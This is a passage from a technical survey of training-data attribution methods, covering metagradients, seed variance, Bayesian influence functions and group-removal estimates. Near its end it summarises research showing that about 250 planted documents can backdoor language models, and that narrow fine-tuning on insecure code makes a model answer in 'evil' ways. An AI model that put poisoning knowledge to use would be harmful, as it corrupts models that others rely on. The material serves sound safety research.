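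The fixed seed also affects the comparison with earlier methods. TRAK and EK-FAC, the two that Ilyas and Engstrom tested, aim to predict average behaviour across seeds. Suppose half the variance in the retrained networks' outputs comes from seed-specific effects. Even a perfect prediction of the average effect would then have a correlation of about 0.71 with the actual outputs. The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 may therefore be partly due to testing with a fixed seed. The comparison also doesn't include ASTRA, which Wang and colleagues introduced later.

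The ResNet-9 trained for 12 epochs with weight decay, whereas Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of example weights disappear only over much longer training. The experiment therefore didn't test how well derivatives predict removals in a network that has trained until example weights lose their effect. For Gemma-2B, the calculation covered only fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters, so pretraining remains untested.

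MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as training the network, for each test output. Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single CIFAR-10 test image, but the running time of those two methods hardly grows with more images. MAGIC should therefore lose its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 test images.

This method suits problems with only one output of interest. For example, *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which demonstrations to collect for training a robot. The output of interest is the total loss on a small set of demonstrations from the place where the robot will work, so each round needs only one metagradient.

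### Making training smooth

An exact derivative is useful for prediction only if it stays roughly the same when the example weights change. For example, if raising a weight by 0.01 increases the loss by 0.002, raising it by 0.02 should increase the loss by about 0.004. If the loss jumps up and down as the weight changes, no method that adds up individual examples' effects can predict it well.

Many standard training routines fail this condition. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of such routines were often infinite and generally useless for improving the training setup. In the recursion, a derivative can become very large in a direction where the curvature is negative, because 1 − ησ is then greater than 1 and each step enlarges the existing derivative. An increase of 1% per step would multiply it by about 4 × 10²¹ over 5,000 steps.

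To measure smoothness, Engstrom and colleagues train the network three times: once normally, once with a small change to the training setup, and once with twice that change. For each parameter, they check whether the second half of the change moves it in the same direction as the first. They score agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1, then average the scores, weighting each parameter by how far it moved overall. Suppose three parameters move by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 overall, and only the one that moved by 0.3 reverses direction. The average is (0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2)/1 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

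They used this score to compare versions of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Several changes made training smoother:

- **Making the network wider** spreads the computation over more units in each layer.
- **Moving batch normalisation** places it before each layer's nonlinear function instead of after it.
- **Scaling down the final outputs** reduces the scores that enter the loss. Engstrom and colleagues divided them by 10 in one experiment.
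- **Replacing max pooling** removes an operation that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a tiny change can switch which value it passes on. Average pooling has no such switch, and MAGIC's ResNet-9 uses another smooth substitute.

For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom changed the optimiser instead. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. When this average is close to zero, a slight change in it greatly changes the step. Adding a small constant inside the square root prevents this.

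Making training smooth reduced accuracy only slightly in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. With 40,000 training images, a smooth setup reached 92.4% accuracy on the test set, compared with 92.8% for its standard counterpart. The most accurate setups were not always smooth, so anyone who wants both has to search for a suitable one. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point was also enough to make training smooth, but the method then cannot measure the effect of data used in those first steps.

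This approach involves both measuring how sensitive a model is to example weights and designing training so that this sensitivity is predictable, though not necessarily small. For example, an output that rises by 100 for every unit of example weight is highly sensitive, but the effect of changing the weight is easy to predict because the response is perfectly smooth.

Engstrom and colleagues measured smoothness by changing the pixels of 1,000 training images, not the example weights. MAGIC's accuracy is indirect evidence that similar design changes work for weights too.

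Results from a smooth network may also carry over only in part to the standard version that people use. In one experiment, the researchers used metagradients to alter 2.5% of the training images so as to lower accuracy as much as possible. Training on the altered images reduced the smooth network's accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, and the standard network's from 92.8% to 82.6%.

### Sharing backward passes among many test examples

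Running a separate backward pass for each of 500 test images takes as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed by measuring combinations of outputs. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass for a weighted sum of losses gives the same weighted sum of their derivatives.

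The results can be arranged in a table with one row for each test example and one column for each training example. A few backward passes give a few combinations of the rows. The method estimates each row as the closest mixture of these combinations. Finding the mixture takes one additional pass forwards through training for each combination.

The best combinations depend on the purpose. Suppose there are only two test examples, with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and we can run only one backward pass. Measuring the first row recovers the table with a relative error of only about 10%, but it gives no information about the second test example. This is a poor result if we care equally about predicting both.

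Chen and colleagues therefore propose two methods. MAGE is designed to recover the table as accurately as possible, so it prioritizes test examples with large gradients. SPELL is designed to achieve a high average LDS. It estimates the length of each row as it goes and rescales the rows so that test examples with small influences count as much as the others.

They tested both methods on 500 test examples, using a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on the TinyStories dataset of short stories. This table gives the average LDS after removing a random 1% of the training data. The method in the last row chooses the combinations using the full table of derivatives, so it can serve only as a benchmark.

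| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | CIFAR-10, 100 passes | TinyStories, 50 passes | TinyStories, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Individual test examples | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Combinations chosen with the full table | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

MAGIC reached 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyStories with all 500 backward passes, so SPELL achieved about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the passes. A better choice of combinations could add only a little, since even those chosen with the full table reached 0.52 and 0.61 with 100 passes. The main obstacle is that test examples depend on the training data in different ways, which a small number of combinations cannot capture. Someone who needs accurate predictions for only 100 test examples would do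 better to run MAGIC on each of them.

MAGE recovered the table most accurately. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL. But MAGE had a lower LDS than random combinations, because a minority of test examples with large influences account for most of the table's total size.

When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 but stayed above 0.99 on TinyStories. As more data is removed, the derivative therefore loses accuracy much faster in some training setups than in others.

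## How sensitivity varies with the random seed and the stage of training

Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds give different outputs. If we change an example's weight and retrain with a new seed, the change in output combines the effect of the weight with the effect of the seed. Keeping the same seed doesn't always separate the two, because a tiny change early in training can lead the rest of the run to a different solution. The effect of an example also depends on when in training we measure it, and can even reverse.

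### Separating the effect of the data from the effect of the seed

Let f(w, s) be the output of a network trained with example weights w and seed s. If we draw w and s independently at random, the law of total variance splits the variance of the output into two parts:

Var(f) = Var_w(E_s[f]) + E_w(Var_s[f])

The first part, which comes from the data, is the variance of the seed-averaged output across choices of w. The second part is the variance between runs with the same w, averaged over w.

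Suppose that removing one random example out of 10,000 changes the loss on a test photograph, averaged over seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.001, and that changing the seed changes the loss with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The choice of example then accounts for about 1% of the variance between single retraining runs. Even a perfect prediction of the average effect would have a correlation of about 0.1 with the results of those runs. Averaging each result over 100 seeds would raise the correlation to 0.71, and averaging over 1,000 would raise it to 0.95.

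Removing a random half of the examples has a much easier effect to detect than removing one. If the effects of individual examples add up, the standard deviation due to the data is 50 times larger than for a single removal, and the data accounts for 96% of the variance. This helps explain why Bae and colleagues found near-zero correlations for single removals, while later tests on random halves of the data gave much better results.

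Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that noise of this kind is the main reason influence estimates seem unable to predict the effect of removing a single example. In their test, predictions had almost no correlation with the results of individual runs, but the two correlated clearly when averaged over seeds.

Using the same seed before and after a change removes the seed's effect only if the seed affects both runs in the same way. This requires the two runs to stay close together.

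### How far two runs drift apart

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how close such runs stay. They copied a partly trained network, changed the copy's parameters slightly, and trained both to the end on identical minibatches. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the training loss rises along the straight line between the two final sets of parameters, compared with the losses at its ends. A large barrier means the runs reached separate low-loss regions.

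For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the starting parameters by 0.01% of their usual scale produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single parameter. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the starting scale produced a barrier.

One of Kwok and colleagues' perturbations was the gradient of a random minibatch, which is similar to taking an extra training step. Changing an example's weight also moves the parameters along a gradient when the example first appears. In a run of 100 epochs, half of the examples first appear in the first 0.5% of training, so a small change in weight could plausibly make two runs diverge. Kwok and colleagues did not test this directly.

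Reordering the hidden units to match did not lower the barriers, as it should have if the two networks differed only in the order of those units. The networks' internal representations also differed more when the barrier was larger. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the runs learned different functions, although they can't rule out that a better matching method would lower the barriers.

Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower initial increase in the learning rate all reduced the divergence, while Adam and weight decay increased it. Combining a wide network with a slow increase in the learning rate did not eliminate the divergence. This helps explain why MAGIC, which compares networks with the same seed, works best when training is smooth.

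Pretrained networks were far less sensitive than randomly initialised ones, but more pretraining did not always reduce sensitivity further. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on two language tasks, the models with 2 million steps of pretraining had larger barriers than those with 20,000 or 200,000.

Removing an example normally changes the later minibatches as well, which can push two runs with the same seed even further apart.

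### Attribution to a distribution of networks

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the randomness as part of what we want to predict. A dataset and a training procedure determine a distribution of trained networks, and each run draws one network from it. The effect of an example is the difference between the distributions that result from training with and without it.

We can measure this difference in several ways. Suppose three runs give outputs of 4, 5 and 6 with a particular example, and 2, 5 and 8 without it. The mean is 5 in both cases, but the variance rises from 0.67 to 6. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here the root-mean-square move is about 1.6.

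To predict the new distribution without retraining, we can train with several seeds, differentiate through each run, and shift each output by the predicted effect of removal. The spread of the outputs can change because the derivative differs between runs. In this example, the predicted shifts would be −2, 0 and +2.

Differentiating through every run is expensive, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues studied what the derivative approaches as training continues. In the earlier recursion, each step changes the derivative d by an amount that is on average proportional to −(Hd + ∇ℓᵢ). Once the parameters have settled at a minimum, H and ∇ℓᵢ stop changing, and d stops changing when Hd = −∇ℓᵢ. The solutions are

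d = −H⁺∇ℓᵢ + v

The matrix H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the curvature in curved directions and ignores flat ones. The first term is therefore the classical influence function. The vector v lies entirely in flat directions and depends on the path training took.

This result doesn't need a convex loss or a single minimum, because each run has its own limit at the minimum it reaches. It does need several other conditions:

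- **Learning rates** must shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A rate proportional to 1/t satisfies both requirements.
- **The loss** must be smooth, and the parameters and the derivative must stay bounded.
- **The run** must approach a local minimum, and gradient descent near the minima must converge quickly enough. If the run approaches a saddle point instead, the derivative generally diverges.
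- **Curvature** at the minima must be either exactly zero or above some fixed positive level.
- **The example's gradient** must have no component in a flat direction. Otherwise, each step would add to the derivative along that direction, and no curvature would shrink it again.

Ordinary training often breaks these conditions. For instance, when a network can separate its training data, cross-entropy makes the parameters grow without limit. Under squared loss, a network that fits every example has ∇ℓᵢ = 0, so the influence function is zero and only v can remain. Changing an example's weight could still move the network along the set of solutions that fit all the data.

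The theorem also describes each run separately, so it does not account for changes in the share of runs that end at each minimum. Suppose half of all runs end at a minimum with output 0 and half at a minimum with output 1. If removing an example changes the split to 40% and 60%, the average output rises by 0.1 even if neither minimum moves. An estimate that only shifts each run to a nearby minimum would predict no change, so averaging the runs' derivatives does not always give the derivative of the average output.

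### Tests of the distributional approach

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the limit on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, predictions from influence functions and from unrolling correlated at about 0.9, and they agreed more closely at lower learning rates. The flat directions contributed very little to the measured outputs, so ignoring v introduced little error in this case.

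They also fitted curves to a small artificial dataset and looked at the prediction for one input. Removing the 30th point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing the 31st shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A ranking by average effect would miss the importance of the 31st point.

The same thing happened with a small network trained on handwritten digits. Influence functions predicted that removing certain images would change the variance of an output a lot but its mean only a little, and retraining confirmed this.

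A larger test used influence functions to choose 5,000 harmful images to remove from CIFAR-10 before training a vision transformer. One version chose the images separately for each of ten seeds, using only the network trained with that seed. The other averaged the influence scores over all ten networks and removed the same images for every seed. Both versions improved test accuracy, but the second improved it more on average.

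Mlodozeniec and colleagues take this as evidence that influence functions describe the distribution better than they describe individual runs. However, averaging ten sets of scores also reduces errors in the scores, such as those from approximating the Hessian. The experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of averaging over training outcomes.

### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer and colleagues also replace a single network with a distribution, but they define the distribution with a formula instead of by repeated training. It gives more probability to parameters with a lower weighted loss:

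p(θ) = e^(−L(θ, w))π(θ)/Z

Here π is a prior distribution over the parameters, and Z, the integral of e^(−L(θ, w))π(θ) over θ, makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, this is the Bayesian posterior with weighted examples.

The average of an output φ is N/Z, where N is the integral of φ(θ)e^(−L(θ, w))π(θ). To find how it depends on wᵢ, we can differentiate N and Z separately:

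1. Since L contains the term wᵢℓᵢ, differentiating e^(−L) with respect to wᵢ multiplies it by −ℓᵢ.
2. The derivative of N divided by Z is therefore −E[φℓᵢ], and the derivative of Z divided by Z is −E[ℓᵢ].
3. By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is −E[φℓᵢ] + E[φ]E[ℓᵢ].

The last expression is minus a covariance:

dE[φ]/dwᵢ = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ)

Raising an example's weight makes parameters with a low loss on that example more probable. If φ tends to be high where that loss is high, the average of φ falls.

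For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss ½(θ − x)² and a flat prior, the distribution of θ is normal with mean 4 and variance ¼. The covariance of θ with the loss on the 10 is −1.5, so the Bayesian influence of the 10 on θ is 1.5, the same as the classical value. When φ is instead the loss on the 10, the classical formula gives −9 and the Bayesian one gives −9.03. The small difference comes from the curvature of the loss.

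This correction matters more for an example that the network fits perfectly under squared loss. The example's classical influence is zero, but its Bayesian influence can be non-zero because nearby parameters do not fit it perfectly.

### Sampling near a trained network

Sampling from the whole distribution is impractical for a large network, so Kreer and colleagues replace the prior with a penalty of ½γ‖θ − θ\*‖², which keeps the samples near the trained parameters θ\*. They draw samples by continuing training with a pull back towards θ\* and random noise added to each step. At every step, they record the losses on the training and test examples, then calculate the covariances from these records.

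The method never computes the Hessian, but the samples still reflect it, staying close to θ\* in steep directions and spreading further in flat ones. Near a minimum, the variance in a direction with curvature σ is roughly 1/(σ + γ), the same factor as in the damped influence formula. As with damping, changing γ changes the quantity being estimated.

Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian method with EK-FAC on a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters, retraining it on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment with five seeds. The two methods had similar scores, though the Bayesian method did slightly better on smaller datasets and EK-FAC did slightly better on larger ones. The scores varied substantially between seeds, but the methods agreed within each seed.

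Two features of the test make the scores hard to compare with earlier results. The influence scores came from a network trained for eight epochs, while the retrained networks had only one. Kreer and colleagues also define the LDS differently, ranking the test examples within each subset instead of ranking the subsets for each test example.

The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. On Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, its best LDS from a wide search over sampling settings was 0.11, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for a plain comparison of gradients. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to poor sampling, which better samplers might fix.

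Which method is faster depends on the size of the network and the number of queries. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on the ResNet-9. On the largest Pythia models tested, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster for 18 queries and 400 training sequences, because EK-FAC first has to estimate the curvature. This initial step matters less as the number of queries grows. The researchers did not check accuracy by retraining at the larger sizes, where the Bayesian method is faster.

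### When an example helps and then harms

The Bayesian influence function doesn't require training to have finished, so we can calculate it at any checkpoint. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses it to follow how an example's influence changes during training.

A two-layer linear network trained on the features of eight living things first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. While the network is learning what animals have in common, giving the dog more weight lowers the loss on the sparrow. Later, when it is learning how mammals differ from birds, giving the dog more weight raises the loss on the sparrow. This increase is largest as the network separates the two groups.

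Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern, as did a formula derived for this network. But Lee and colleagues chose the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results, so the agreement supports the pattern more strongly than the sampling method.

They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, while removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. These times matched the low and high points of the measured influence.

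A covariance formula explains why influence might peak at such transitions. Suppose the distribution of parameters is split between an old solution, with probability p, and a new one, with probability 1 − p. The covariance of the losses on examples i and j is then the average covariance within each solution plus

p(1 − p) × (change in mean loss on i) × (change in mean loss on j)

If moving from the old solution to the new one lowers the dog's loss by 0.4 and raises the sparrow's by 0.2, this term is −0.02 when p is ½ and −0.007 when p is 0.1. The sensitivity is minus the covariance, so extra weight on the dog raises the sparrow's average loss, and this effect is largest halfway through the transition. The term describes how the weight changes the probability of each solution, an effect that is left out when each run is only shifted to a nearby minimum.

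This argument assumes that training behaves like sampling from a Bayesian posterior, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link to SGD is unproved. The penalty that keeps samples near one checkpoint may prevent them from reaching the other solution, in which case the measured influence would miss part of the peak.

They found similar changes in Pythia language models. One group of tokens continued patterns from earlier in the text. Models learn to predict such tokens with a mechanism called an induction circuit. Their influence on each other began to grow after about 128 training steps, strengthened for about 30,000 steps and then weakened. Earlier research had found that the circuit forms and declines at about the same times. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training but later hindered each other.

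These matches in timing don't show that the tokens caused the changes, but an experiment with example weights gives more direct evidence. Giving the repeated patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its formation significantly more than doing so earlier.

A single total for the whole run can hide such reversals. If an example lowers a loss by 0.3 early in training and raises it by 0.3 later, its total effect is zero, yet giving it extra weight only in the early stage would help. Unrolling can separate the contributions of different steps, but those contributions describe effects on the final network rather than on the network at each stage.

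### Which question each measure answers

To explain why a particular network made a mistake, we need to know how the data affected that network, given its seed and data order. Exact unrolling gives the derivative for that training run. The derivative may not hold for another seed, and it predicts the effect of removing examples well only if the removal doesn't lead training to a different solution.

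Someone choosing data for future networks needs to know how an example changes the distribution of outputs that the training procedure produces over many seeds. A hospital that retrains its network every month, for instance, may want to keep an example that makes the results more consistent, even if removing it would leave average accuracy unchanged.

The local Bayesian influence function describes how the average output over parameters near one checkpoint responds to an example's weight. Repeating the calculation at several checkpoints shows when in training the example matters. The average doesn't include networks trained from other starting points, so we have to retrain to find out whether the result also applies to them.

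## From small weight changes to removing examples

For the mean of four numbers, extrapolating the derivative from a weight of 1 to a weight of 0 recovered three-quarters of the effect of removing the largest number. The extrapolation can be much less accurate, even in a model with two parameters and no randomness.

### The jump at zero weight

Take a linear model with two training examples, whose inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and whose correct answers are both 1. Each parameter affects only one example. Let t be the second parameter and w the second example's weight, so that this example contributes ½w(t − 1)² to the loss. With a small ridge penalty of ½ × 0.01t², the best value of t is

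t = w/(w + 0.01)

| Example weight w | Parameter t | Derivative of t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.0098 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 83 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

At w = 1, the derivative predicts that removing the example lowers t from 0.990 to 0.980, but removal lowers it to 0. Almost all of the fall happens at very small weights, since cutting the weight by 90% still leaves t at 0.909.

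The leverage correction still works here. The example's leverage is 1/1.01, and dividing the derivative by one minus the leverage gives the correct fall of 0.990. However, this division multiplies both the derivative and any error in it by 101.

Without the penalty, t is 1 for every positive weight, in line with the theorem of Zhai and colleagues. When the weight is 0, the loss doesn't depend on t, so gradient descent leaves t where it started. If t started at 0, it jumps from 1 to 0 as the weight reaches 0. The derivative at w = 1 is 0 and the leverage is 1, so the correction becomes 0/0. All the higher derivatives are also 0, so adding more terms to the approximation doesn't help.

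### Why many removals are still predictable

The jump appears only after infinitely long training. If gradient descent starts at t = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty, then after k steps

t = 1 − (1 − 0.1w)^k

This changes smoothly with w, even at zero. After 10 steps, t is 0.65 and its derivative at w = 1 is 0.39, so the derivative predicts about 60% of the effect of removal. After 100 steps, t is almost exactly 1 and the derivative is only 0.0003, so it predicts almost none of the effect. The longer the model trains on an example it can fit perfectly, the less of the effect of removal the derivative predicts.

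The effect of removing an example is also easier to predict when the training set contains similar examples. Suppose the training set contains ten copies of the second example, and we restore the ridge penalty. Removing one copy lowers t by 0.00011, and the derivative predicts a fall of 0.00010. The estimate is accurate because the nine remaining copies keep t nearly unchanged.

Both reasons probably help explain MAGIC's near-perfect scores for random removals of 1% of the data. The image classifier tested was trained for only 12 epochs, and most of its training images probably resembled many others. The test is also a weak check of MAGIC's predictions for images that nothing else in the data can replace, such as rare examples that a network has memorised. Each image is missing from only about one in a hundred of the random subsets, so a large error for one image barely affects the overall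 score.

Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's accuracy declined as they removed more of the data, up to 20% of it. They attribute the decline to curvature, because the slope changes as more weights go to zero. They argue that MAGIC is close to the best possible linear prediction for small removals, so better predictions for large ones would need more than a sum of separate effects.

### Removing a group of examples

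The usual way to estimate the effect of removing a group is to add up the estimates for its members. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the derivatives predict that removing the 3 raises the mean by 0.25 and removing the 10 lowers it by 1.5. The estimate for removing both is therefore a fall of 1.25, but the mean actually falls by 2.5, from 4 to 1.5.

Part of the error comes from extrapolating each derivative. Removing only the 3 raises the mean by 0.33, and removing only the 10 lowers it by 2, which adds up to a fall of 1.67. Removing both lowers the mean by 2.5. The extra 0.83 comes from an interaction between the two numbers, since removing the 3 raises the mean while the 10 is present but lowers it once the 10 is gone.

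A second-order approximation includes both kinds of error:

change ≈ Σᵢ Δᵢfᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Δᵢ²fᵢᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ ΔᵢΔⱼfᵢⱼ

Here Δᵢ is the change in example i's weight, which is −1 for removal, and fᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The curvature fᵢᵢ describes how this derivative changes with the example's own weight, and the interaction fᵢⱼ describes how it changes with the weight of example j. For the 3 and the 10, the three terms are −1.25, −0.31 and −0.31. They add up to −1.88, which is closer to the true change but still too small in magnitude, because removing half the data is a large change in the weights.

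A Newton step handles large changes better. It subtracts the group's share of the curvature, H_S, from the Hessian H before inverting:

change in parameters ≈ (H − H_S)⁻¹ × (sum of the group's gradients)

In the example, the gradients of the 3 and the 10 add up to −5 and the remaining curvature is 4 − 2 = 2, which gives the exact change of −2.5. The Newton step is always exact for linear models with squared loss. It takes more computation than adding up derivatives because each group needs its own inverse.

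### How well group estimates work

Koh, Ang and colleagues compared the sum of derivatives with the actual effect of retraining in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, for tasks such as detecting spam and predicting hospital readmissions. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Many groups consisted of similar examples, or examples that strongly influenced the same prediction, because removing these should change the model more than removing random examples.

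The predicted effects were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99. The Newton step predicted most of the actual effects closely, so most of the error came from ignoring the group's contribution to the curvature.

Koh and colleagues also showed that good rankings are not guaranteed. For example, suppose that lists A and B each contain nine 0s and one 10, and that a model's output is the average of A plus the average of B. If we remove the nine 0s from A and the 10 from B, the derivatives predict a rise of 0.9 from the first change and a fall of 0.9 from the second, for no net change. But the average of A actually rises from 1 to 10 and the average of B falls from 1 to 0, so the output rises by 8. The derivatives underestimate the first change by a factor of 10 but the second by only 10%.

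The estimates were also useful for naturally occurring groups. In a dataset of sentence pairs, Koh and colleagues estimated how much each paid writer's examples affected a model's performance. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the results of retraining, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a writer contributed did not predict that writer's influence, which suggests that counting examples is a poor way to divide credit.

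These results are for logistic regression, where training has a single solution. In neural networks, removing a group can also lead training to a different solution, and neither the sum of derivatives nor the Newton step accounts for this.

### Splitting a group into clusters

In the example with two lists, the group's predicted effect is zero because two large effects cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the estimated effects vary within a group, using half the variance of the members' influence scores. Unlike the total, this measure distinguishes a group whose effects cancel, for which it is positive, from a group whose members all have no effect, for which it is zero.

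The tests used random groups of 1% of the training data on a logistic regression, a small fully connected network and a ResNet-9. In all three models, the usual estimate tended to have a larger error for groups with more internal variation.

Their method divides a group into clusters of examples with similar estimated effects on the parameters. It then multiplies each cluster's contribution by a separate coefficient, which it chooses using the curvature of the removed examples, including interactions between clusters. In the two-list example, a single coefficient cannot help because any multiple of zero is zero. With one cluster for each list, coefficients of 10 and 1.11 give the correct rise of 8.

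Choi and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike rank correlation, falls when predictions are the wrong size. Using one coefficient for the whole group was more accurate than the usual sum on all three models. Using two clusters instead of one raised the median R² from 0.891 to 0.945 for the logistic regression with 30% of the data removed. The gains were smaller for the ResNet-9, from 0.965 to 0.975 with 1% removed, and for the fully connected network, from 0.993 to 0.995 with 10% removed.

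However, they compared the predictions with the proximal Bregman response function, not with retraining. The results show that clustering improves the estimate of a local response, but whether it also improves predictions of retraining is untested.

### Finding the most damaging small subset

Broderick and colleagues search for the most damaging small group of examples to remove, relying on the fact that the usual estimate is additive. If ψᵢ is the derivative of the result with respect to example i's weight, removing a set of examples should lower the result by the sum of their ψᵢ. Ranking the examples by ψᵢ therefore finds the set with the largest predicted effect.

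They test whether a finding would stay statistically significant by applying the same procedure to the end of the confidence interval nearest zero instead of to the estimate.

The derivatives also show how this sensitivity differs from sampling error. The standard error of an estimate is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared ψᵢ. If the ψᵢ are normally distributed, removing the most influential 1% of N observations shifts the estimate by about 0.0266√N standard errors. With 10,000 observations this is 2.7 standard errors, and with a million it is 27. A result from a large sample can therefore be many standard errors from zero and still depend on 1% of the data.

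Oregon used a lottery to decide which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, a public health insurance program. Researchers studying the lottery estimated that coverage led to a 9.9 percentage point increase in the share of people who said their health was not poor. The standard error was 1.8 points, so the estimate was more than five standard errors from zero. When Broderick and colleagues removed 219 people, or 0.94% of the sample, the estimate became −3.0 points with a standard error of 1.5, a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

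The method deliberately removed the people who most supported the original finding, so the new result doesn't show that the insurance harmed people's health. Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a finding this fragile as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population. Some other findings in the studies they examined held after 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

### When the search misses the subset

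Even if a conclusion survives the removal of the highest-ranked examples, removing a different subset might still reverse it. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for realistic datasets in which the search misses a subset of less than 1% of the data whose removal would reverse the sign of an estimate. They found several such failures in ordinary linear regression.

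One cause is a point that pulls the fitted line so close to itself that its error almost disappears. In linear regression, ψᵢ is proportional to the point's error, so such a point can look unimportant. For example, suppose we fit a line through the origin to ten points at x = 1, five with y = 29 and five with y = −31, and one distant point at (100, 100). The slope is 0.998. The derivative for the distant point is 0.0020, compared with 0.0028 for each point with y = 29. If we can remove only one point to lower the slope, the top-ranked choice is a point with y = 29, but removing it lowers the slope only to 0.995. Removing the distant point would lower it to −1.

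Ranking points by the exact effect of removing each one solves this problem, but it can still fail when one outlier hides the effect of another, which statisticians call masking. If the data contain two copies of the distant point, removing just one barely changes the fitted line because the other still pulls the line toward it.

A greedy search removes the point with the largest exact effect, refits the model and repeats. Once it has removed one of two matching outliers, the effect of removing the other becomes visible. This was the only method to pass all of Huang and colleagues' tests, on both artificial and real data.

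Greedy search can also fail. With two copies of the distant point and a limit of two removals, it first removes a point with y = 29, because this lowers the slope slightly more than removing one copy. It then removes one copy and ends with a slope of 0.995. Removing both copies would have given a slope of −1.

Greedy search is also hard to use on neural networks. Refitting a linear regression takes little compute, but removing 1% of 50,000 training images one at a time would mean retraining a network 500 times, even if influence functions estimated the effects between rounds. For large networks, the practical option is to rank the examples once and retrain without the highest-ranked ones. As before, the result is only a lower bound on the most damaging change, and the retraining has to use the same seed.

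### Small subsets in language models

A small share of the training data can also have a large effect on a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in pretraining data to give models an unwanted behaviour. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on much more clean text.

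The share of poisoned documents therefore predicted their effect poorly. In the model with two inputs, the parameter t depends on the total weight of examples with input (0, 1), and adding examples with input (1, 0) doesn't change it. Similarly, if little of the clean text is relevant to the planted behaviour, adding more clean text may not weaken that behaviour. This analogy doesn't explain why about 250 poisoned documents were needed.

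The AI safety organisation FAR.AI used influence scores to select the training data that contributed to an unwanted trait. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on datasets that included bad medical advice and insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Another language model rated how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were.

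Kowal and colleagues measured how each training example affects a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, rather than how it affects one output. They found that ordinary influence scores are often highest for examples that merely share words with the chosen output.

Training on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest scores could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the model's "evil" score was about 10% with the selected examples and about 1% with all of them. If every example had a fixed effect and none reduced the trait, a subset could not have a larger effect than the whole dataset. So either the other examples weakened the trait, or the selected ones had more effect when the model trained on them alone.

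This experiment set at least 80% of the example weights to zero, which is far beyond the range where a derivative should predict the size of an effect. The scores were still useful because the researchers needed them only to rank examples, and they measured the effect by training new models.

Kowal and colleagues also used rankings to reduce the trait. On a public dataset of conversations with assistants, they kept the 5% of examples that seemed safest, using a gradient-free method that measures how strongly each example activates the trait's direction. A model trained on these examples followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data and had a substantially lower "evil" score. The gradient-free methods ran more than 20 times faster than those that use gradients, but were less reliable when the fine-tuning data differed greatly from the conversations used to test the model.

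## How example weights affect the stability of the optimiser

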